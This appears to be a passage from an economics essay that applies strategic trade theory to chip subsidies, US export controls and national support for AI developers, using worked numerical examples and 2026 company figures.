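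As a separate check, Goldberg and colleagues compared production costs across countries after allowing for wages, quality, technology and experience. Relative to Taiwan, costs were 6.3 per cent lower in China, 6.6 per cent lower in South Korea and 6.8 per cent lower in Japan. They interpreted these gaps as subsidies, though any other unmeasured factor that lowered costs would have the same effect.

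Governments have added to these programmes since 2022. The European Union adopted its own Chips Act in 2023, and in 2024 China gave the Big Fund a third round of 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. In 2025 the United States raised its tax credit for chip plants from 25 to 35 per cent. It also took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, partly in exchange for grants it had already promised, so taxpayers get a share of any profit the subsidy creates.

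Goldberg and colleagues noted that the chip industry's high profits could give governments a profit-shifting motive, but that policymakers seldom argue on that basis. Governments gave economic growth or development as a reason for 38 of the 58 measures, international competitiveness for 23, resilience for 10 and national security for 6. They may still have a profit-shifting motive when they cite competitiveness, since the study's category for it includes expanding exports.

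When several countries subsidise at once, the world may gain overall, as it did in the first section's subsidy war. Goldberg and colleagues argue that learning could add to this benefit. If firms learn the most from the first units they make, spreading production across countries lowers costs in several places and makes it harder for one firm to dominate. Know-how that crosses borders also lowers costs for firms that received no subsidy. But the gains shrink if subsidies move production to inefficient firms, or if firms and governments stop know-how from crossing borders. Goldberg and colleagues have not yet published a simulation of several countries subsidising at once.

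### Why a control is a loss in the basic model

An export control is a legal limit on what may be sold abroad, or to whom. Suppose the home government in the first section's example caps exports at 20 units, half of what its firm would otherwise sell. The foreign firm raises its output from 40 to 50, whereas the subsidy led it to produce less. The price rises from 50 to 60, home profit falls from 1,600 to 1,000, and foreign profit rises from 1,600 to 2,500.

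Price competition makes a mild export control more attractive. In the second section's price example, capping home sales at 105 instead of the usual 112 would raise home income as much as the best export tax did, provided the home firm raised its price until sales matched the cap. But a cap below 98, which would cut sales by more than an eighth, would leave the country worse off than no cap. Halving sales would reduce home income from 6,272 to 4,928. Eaton and Grossman's argument therefore offers little support for a severe control.

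In August 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, and in December it announced it would take 25 per cent of the revenue from sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip. These charges have the form of the export tax in Eaton and Grossman's theorem, but they are not necessarily the best tax.

A charge on revenue may hardly affect the price. A firm that keeps 75 per cent of its revenue and has a unit cost of 10 chooses the same output as one that keeps all its revenue and has a unit cost of 13.3. If the unit cost were zero, as in the price example, the charge would not change the firm's best price, so the rival would have no reason to raise its own. The further a chip's price is above its production cost, the more the charge moves money from shareholders to the government instead of changing the price. But a taxed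 sale still adds to national income compared with a complete ban.

### What could justify the loss

Chips are also an input for AI developers, so an export control could shift profit in the market for AI services. Suppose a home and a foreign developer compete as the two chipmakers do and each earns 1,600. If each unit of the foreign developer's service needs one chip, and the cap makes that chip cost 10 more, the home developer's profit rises by 278. The home chipmaker loses 600, so the AI market would have to be more than twice as large for the country to gain overall, even if the home developer's chip costs did not rise.

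More elaborate models support export controls. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites two from 2024. Clayton and colleagues argue that export controls may be the best policy for a dominant country even if they destroy value for its own firms. Liu and colleagues use a model that includes technology transfers and find that comprehensive chip restrictions could raise welfare in the country that imposes them.

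A government may also want to keep chips from a foreign military. The Brander–Spencer model does not include this aim, but it can help estimate what pursuing it costs. In the example, the cap withholds 20 home chips at a cost of 600, but buyers get only 10 fewer chips because the rival makes up the rest. If the rival's factories were already full, buyers would get 20 fewer, and a price of 70 would limit the loss to 400. A control therefore achieves more at a lower cost when buyers have no good substitute.

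That advantage may not last. An export control keeps foreign chips out of the rival's home market, much as Japan closed its own market, so the rival's chipmakers gain protected sales and learn from the added production. With a 20 per cent learning rate, a chipmaker that produces a quarter more throughout, as the foreign firm does under the cap, has a unit cost about 7 per cent lower than it otherwise would.

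Controls on chipmaking equipment and know-how work in the opposite direction. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Cutting off that technology could reduce how much a country's chipmakers learn by more than the protected market increases it, but only if other suppliers cut it off too.

### What the controls did to trade

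Bonnet and colleagues examined four rounds of US controls between June 2020 and November 2023, using monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports of the restricted products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of unrestricted chip-related products to China.

The study's preferred estimate is that the export controls reduced US chip exports to China by about 22 per cent, equivalent to the effect of an export tax of roughly 4 per cent. The evidence for the 22 per cent figure is only moderately strong. A second method, which considered only continuing trade, gave a fall of 36 per cent, equivalent to a tax of about 7 per cent. The study found no clear change in US exports of chipmaking equipment.

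Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by about 66 per cent, or $11.45 billion a year. The European Union's exports rose by 139 per cent and Japan's by 65 per cent. By the same method, the overall increase was equivalent to an export subsidy of about 13 per cent, or 4.5 per cent if only continuing trade is counted. The exception was Taiwan, whose exports of both equipment and chips to China fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to Taiwan's close ties with the US industry.

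Part of this increase may be temporary. Chinese firms had reason to buy early because they expected tighter controls, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own restrictions on equipment in 2023. But the increase grew after about eight months and lasted until the end of the data, so Bonnet and colleagues think it may reflect a lasting change of suppliers.

Chip exports from other countries did not clearly change on average, unlike in the example, where a foreign exporter fills the gap. China's share of world chip production rose sharply in 2023, while its exports of the types of chips under US control fell by about 18 per cent. Bonnet and colleagues infer that the extra output went to Chinese buyers. We would expect this if the controls sheltered Chinese chipmakers from foreign competition, but China had planned much of the new capacity before the controls. The data also do not separate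 advanced chips from older ones, so the controls may still have slowed China's most advanced production.

### The rules in late 2026

The US Commerce Department has since extended its controls from the sale of chips to their use from abroad. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new rule would bring much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres overseas. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, even if the companies only rent that power remotely.

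The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. In the basic model, this adds to the loss because it restricts US firms in more markets where they might earn rent. But Morrison Foerster note that the rule exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters, provided the seller reports the transaction. US-owned data centres in those five countries can therefore get chips more easily than their local competitors, so a rule written for security reasons may also shift profit to US firms.

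## Does the argument carry over to national support for AI?

By 2018, governments were also funding AI directly through centres such as the Vector Institute in Toronto, hoping to give their own regions an advantage. Goldfarb and Trefler (2018), in *AI and International Trade*, asked whether trade theory could justify this funding. They set out conditions under which support for AI could make a country richer, but did not endorse subsidies in general.

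### A case built on conditions

Goldfarb and Trefler begin with a country that has two industries, search engines and clothing. Production workers can work in either, scientists are useful only in search, and nobody can emigrate. A country with more scientists exports more search services. No firm earns rent and no know-how spreads between firms, so a government has nothing to correct and free trade is best. Restricting imports of search services, as China did with Google, helps local scientists but can hurt other workers and consumers.

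Profit appears once scientists differ in quality. Each firm now has a chief scientist of quality q, and a better scientist attracts a larger share of users, p(q). The firm also chooses how much effort, a, to put into advertising, which brings in revenue r(a) per unit of user share and costs c(a). Before paying the scientist, it earns

p(q)r(a) − c(a).

Advertising effort earns more when more people see the result, so the firms with the best scientists also advertise most. Suppose a firm with p users earns p·r(a) from advertising effort a, at a cost of c(a). If r(a) = a and c(a) = a²/2, the best effort is p and the profit is p²/2, so a firm with twice as many users earns four times the profit. A policy that expands the industry at home can capture some of this profit from foreign firms, as in Brander and Spencer's model.

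Goldfarb and Trefler then raise three objections. First, profits attract new firms until no rent is left, which is the free-entry problem discussed in the second section. Second, firms have a reason to capture the officials who hand out the money. Third, foreign governments may retaliate, and a trade war leaves both countries worse off. Goldfarb and Trefler add that AI meets all the conditions that Marc Busch identified in 2001 as likely to lead to a trade war.

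Economies of scale in data answer the first objection, but not the other two. A search engine with more users collects more data, which improves its results and attracts still more users. The advantage has limits, because the accuracy of a prediction grows only with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times the data. Google argued that Microsoft, with billions of searches, already had plenty of data. Microsoft replied that many searches are so rare that it might see them only two or three times. If people choose a search engine by how well it handles rare searches, a newcomer will struggle to catch up.

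Goldfarb and Trefler represent this by assuming that a firm's share of users rises faster and faster with the quality of its scientist, an assumption they call "ad hoc". A few very profitable firms then dominate the world market. Their example is Google, with 1.8 billion monthly visitors in 2017, and its Chinese counterpart Baidu, with 0.5 billion. If China subsidises Baidu or excludes Google, Baidu's share and profits rise and China gains. Whether the United States ends up worse off than before depends on the details of the model.

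Goldfarb and Trefler compare this to the market for large passenger jets, which had room for only two manufacturers. European subsidies to Airbus eventually forced out the American firm McDonnell Douglas. They think these enormous subsidies "may nevertheless have been valuable" for European taxpayers. But they also point out that the subsidies lasted more than four decades, so help meant to get a firm started can become permanent.

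The last condition is that know-how stays in the country. Goldfarb and Trefler use a model in which a firm's productivity is proportional to Q^α, where Q is the output of a whole industry and α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.2 and a country doubles its AI output. If Q is national output, productivity at home rises by about 15 per cent. If Q is world output, and the country started with a quarter of it, productivity at home rises by less than 5 per cent, and foreign firms get the same improvement without raising their own output.

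The evidence in 2018 was mixed on whether AI knowledge stays local. Researchers published their algorithms openly, but expertise remained concentrated in a few cities. DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, opened its first office outside the UK in Edmonton because the researcher Richard Sutton lived there. Goldfarb and Trefler supported a plan by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others to train many more AI scientists in Canada, but worried that the graduates would leave. They suggested a rule like Singapore's, which makes students repay their loans if they do not work in the country for a minimum period.

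Even when all the conditions hold, the gains may not be widely shared. The policy works by making large, profitable firms larger and more profitable, and Goldfarb and Trefler warn that such firms probably contribute to inequality and to labour's falling share of income.

### Who earns the rent

In late 2026, most of the visible profit in AI goes to Nvidia, a chip designer, rather than to the companies that develop leading models. Nvidia reported an operating profit equal to 67 per cent of its revenue. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a small operating loss. OpenAI's loss exceeded its revenue, according to documents described in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

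| Company | Quarter ending in 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Operating profit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 25 October | 115.8 | 77.5 |
| Anthropic | 30 September | 17.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 30 September | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) |

Anthropic had an operating margin of 15 per cent, excluding stock-based pay and a charitable donation programme, while OpenAI's adjusted margin was −109 per cent. Their revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

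Profit shifting can occur even when a firm makes a loss. In the Brander–Spencer model, a country gains from an extra sale if the price exceeds the cost of serving that customer, whatever the firm has already spent on research. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an analysis for the Chinese business site Huxiu, put OpenAI's gross margin at 39 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, so its sales brought in more than their direct cost. But OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research that quarter, almost four times its gross profit of $2.2 billion. If a developer has to keep spending at that rate to keep its customers, the extra sales leave no rent for the country.

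Nvidia's profit does not prove that it earns rent. Goldfarb and Trefler note that the firms that survive in an industry always show an operating profit, even if investors expected only to break even when the firms entered. Still, a margin as large as Nvidia's is hard to explain without some rent.

If the rent belongs to a supplier, a subsidy to the supplier's customers may mostly benefit the supplier. Suppose the two firms in the first section's example are AI developers, and each unit of their service requires one chip from a single foreign chipmaker. For simplicity, the chips cost nothing to make. The chipmaker knows about any subsidy before it sets its price, and it charges both developers the same price. Without a subsidy, it charges 60, and each developer sells 20 units and earns 400.

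If the chip price stayed at 60, the home government's best subsidy would be 15 per unit, and the country would gain 50. But the chipmaker raises its price by a quarter of any subsidy. This lowers the best subsidy to about 7, which earns the country 11 and the chipmaker 139. A government that overlooked the price increase and paid 15 would make its country about 5 poorer. If the chipmaker were also a home firm, the subsidy of 7 would raise national income by about 151. The argument for subsidising AI developers is therefore stronger for the United States, where Nvidia is based, than for a country that imports its chips.

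### Concentration and entry

Economists often measure how few sellers a market has with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal sellers score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated or collected the index for each stage of AI production.

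| Market | Largest sellers | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | Top firm has 19% | About 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Top three have 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm has about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML has 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |

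Packaging joins memory and processor into a working AI chip, and lithography machines print the circuits. The figure for AI models is the least certain, because it comes from one day's use of OpenRouter, a platform that passes customers' requests to many models. Its customers probably switch between models more readily than most AI users do. The figure also measures use rather than revenue, so a cheap model can have a large share without earning much.

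High concentration does not prove that firms are earning rent. Two equal sellers have a concentration score of 5,000 whether they compete on quantity or on price. In the first section's example, they compete on quantity and charge 50 for a good that costs 10. If they sold the same good but competed on price, they would undercut each other until the price fell to 10 and the rent was gone. Akimitsu also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a market may become more concentrated because efficient firms win customers, not because competition has weakened.

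In a 2025 paper, Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra expect the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, to have few sellers in the long run. According to Akimitsu, they show that economies of scale and scope in computing power, data and talent push this market toward concentration. This tendency may not yet have had its full effect, because developers are still cutting prices to win customers. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. In July, OpenAI cut the price of one model by 20 per cent and another by 80 per cent, which 张 attributes partly to competition from open models such as Kimi and DeepSeek.

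The result is different when Akimitsu groups developers by country. The index for organisations producing leading models then rises from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 leading models of 2025 and American ones 68. The market is split mainly between two countries, like Brander and Spencer's duopoly, but each country has several developers rather than one. If a government subsidised all of its developers, part of the subsidy would pay them to take sales from one another, as the second section showed.

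### From data to computing power

In 2018, Goldfarb and Trefler considered staff the main cost of building an AI team, since firms could often rent hardware and use free software. Computing power now costs far more than they expected. Akimitsu cites an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models doubled about every six months during the deep-learning era. Tully (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half its revenue. By its next filing, the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

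Computing power is a barrier for new AI developers, but it is for sale, so a government can help them enter by paying for it. This makes AI more like the aircraft industry and less like search, where a company gets its data from its users and a newcomer cannot buy the same advantage with money alone. The cost of computing power still protects existing AI firms from rivals without government backing, but not from each other.

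A government that wanted to push a foreign developer out of the market, as Europe did with McDonnell Douglas, would find it harder once the developer had committed its money. Tully counted $630 billion in computing contracts in Anthropic's original filing, 70 per cent of which it could not cancel. A firm that has to pay for its computers whether or not it uses them has good reason to keep selling. As the entry example in the second section showed, a subsidy earns a country much less once the rival has paid to enter.

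Governments can also subsidise AI with data instead of money. Goldfarb and Trefler's example is Ontario, whose government holds health records on 14 million people. Giving only domestic firms access to such records would be an indirect subsidy. Weak privacy rules would be another, if they let domestic firms collect more data than their foreign competitors can. Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker found that online advertising in Europe became about 65 per cent less effective after a privacy rule came into force in 2004. Countries might therefore compete by weakening their rules. That would save taxpayers money but reduce privacy for the people whose data the firms use.

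### When users attract users

If an AI product becomes more useful as more people use it, a subsidy may do more than move profit. Hashimzade and Sun (2026), in *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, studied two countries with one firm each. The firms compete on quantity, both governments subsidise research, and the home government can tax the foreign firm's sales. All the buyers live in the home country. Each firm's price is

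a + r − (1 − b)q − mz,

where a is basic demand, r is the quality added by research, q is the firm's own sales and z is its rival's. The number b measures how strongly users attract users. If b is 0, one more sale lowers the firm's price by 1, but if b is 0.5 it lowers the price by only 0.5. The number m measures how similar the products are, from 1 for identical products to 0 for unrelated ones. It is negative if each product makes the other more useful.

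Buyers ignore the benefit their purchases bring to other users, so they buy too little. A research subsidy can correct this by raising sales. In Hashimzade and Sun's simulations, the home country always gains from the contest between the two governments. When m is 0.25, the foreign country loses however strong the network effect is. When m is 0.01, both countries gain once the effect is strong enough. They gain more readily from research that improves products than from research that lowers costs, because better products raise demand directly.

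In this model, the foreign government also raises its research subsidy when the home government does, whereas in the first section's example each government lowered its export subsidy when the other raised its own. Network effects make the foreign subsidy larger too. If m is 0.25 and there is no home subsidy, Hashimzade and Sun's parameter values imply that the foreign government should pay for about 2 per cent of its firm's cost-cutting research when b is 0, and about 4.5 per cent when b is 0.3.

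Hashimzade and Sun had chips, electric vehicles and batteries in mind. General-purpose AI models seem closer to the case where one country gains and the other loses, since OpenRouter's customers divide their use among a dozen suppliers. Both countries would be more likely to gain if they supported products that work together, such as one country's model and the other's specialised software.

### How fast know-how spreads

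The top AI developers have only a short lead over their followers. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, write that recent Chinese models trailed American ones by only a few months. Many customers seem willing to accept that gap. According to Akimitsu, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, drew about 66 per cent of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

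A short lag limits how long a subsidised developer can charge extra for having the best model, however the followers caught up. It does not show how much they learned from the leaders, because they may have made the same discoveries independently, and Bloomfield and Gordon attribute part of China's progress to American chips. A short lead can still have value, since three months of sales brought Anthropic $17 billion in revenue.

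Open-weight models come close to the extreme case in which Goldfarb and Trefler expect a subsidy to help the whole world without giving the country that pays for it any special advantage. Foreign firms can download and use a model without paying for its development. They do not automatically learn how to build the next one, so some know-how may stay with the developer. A country that imports AI can also use free models without supporting a developer of its own, which reduces the income it could gain from a national champion.

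### A control that stopped sales everywhere

In June 2026, the US government used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's latest models. According to Bloomfield and Gordon, the order covered everyone who was not a "U.S. person", even people inside the United States, so Anthropic effectively had to shut the models off worldwide. The government restored access 18 days later. At its average rate for the second quarter, Anthropic would earn about $2.3 billion in 18 days, but it probably lost less than that because the order covered only its latest models.

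In the first section's example, stopping all the home firm's sales would eliminate its profit of 1,600 and raise the foreign firm's profit from 1,600 to 3,600, because the foreign firm would become a monopolist. Anthropic's rivals had less time to benefit, but a foreign customer who has lost access once has a reason to keep a second supplier. The order also cut off buyers at home, a loss the third-country version of the model leaves out.

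Bloomfield and Gordon want stricter and more stable export controls, combined with tax credits for the firms that lose sales. They mainly want to preserve America's technological lead rather than raise national income. Firms invest more in research when they can sell to a larger market, so controls that shrink the market also weaken the research they are meant to protect. They point out that businesses paid for 75 per cent of American research and development in 2024, up from 33 per cent in 1960, when the federal government could make up for lost exports with grants and purchases.

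Bloomfield and Gordon concede that the objection to giving public money to some of the world's richest companies has "some force". Nvidia alone returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders in the quarter to October 2026, so a shortage of cash does not limit its research. A tax credit would help only if it led firms to do research they would not otherwise have done. Bloomfield and Gordon think past research subsidies show that governments can design such a credit.
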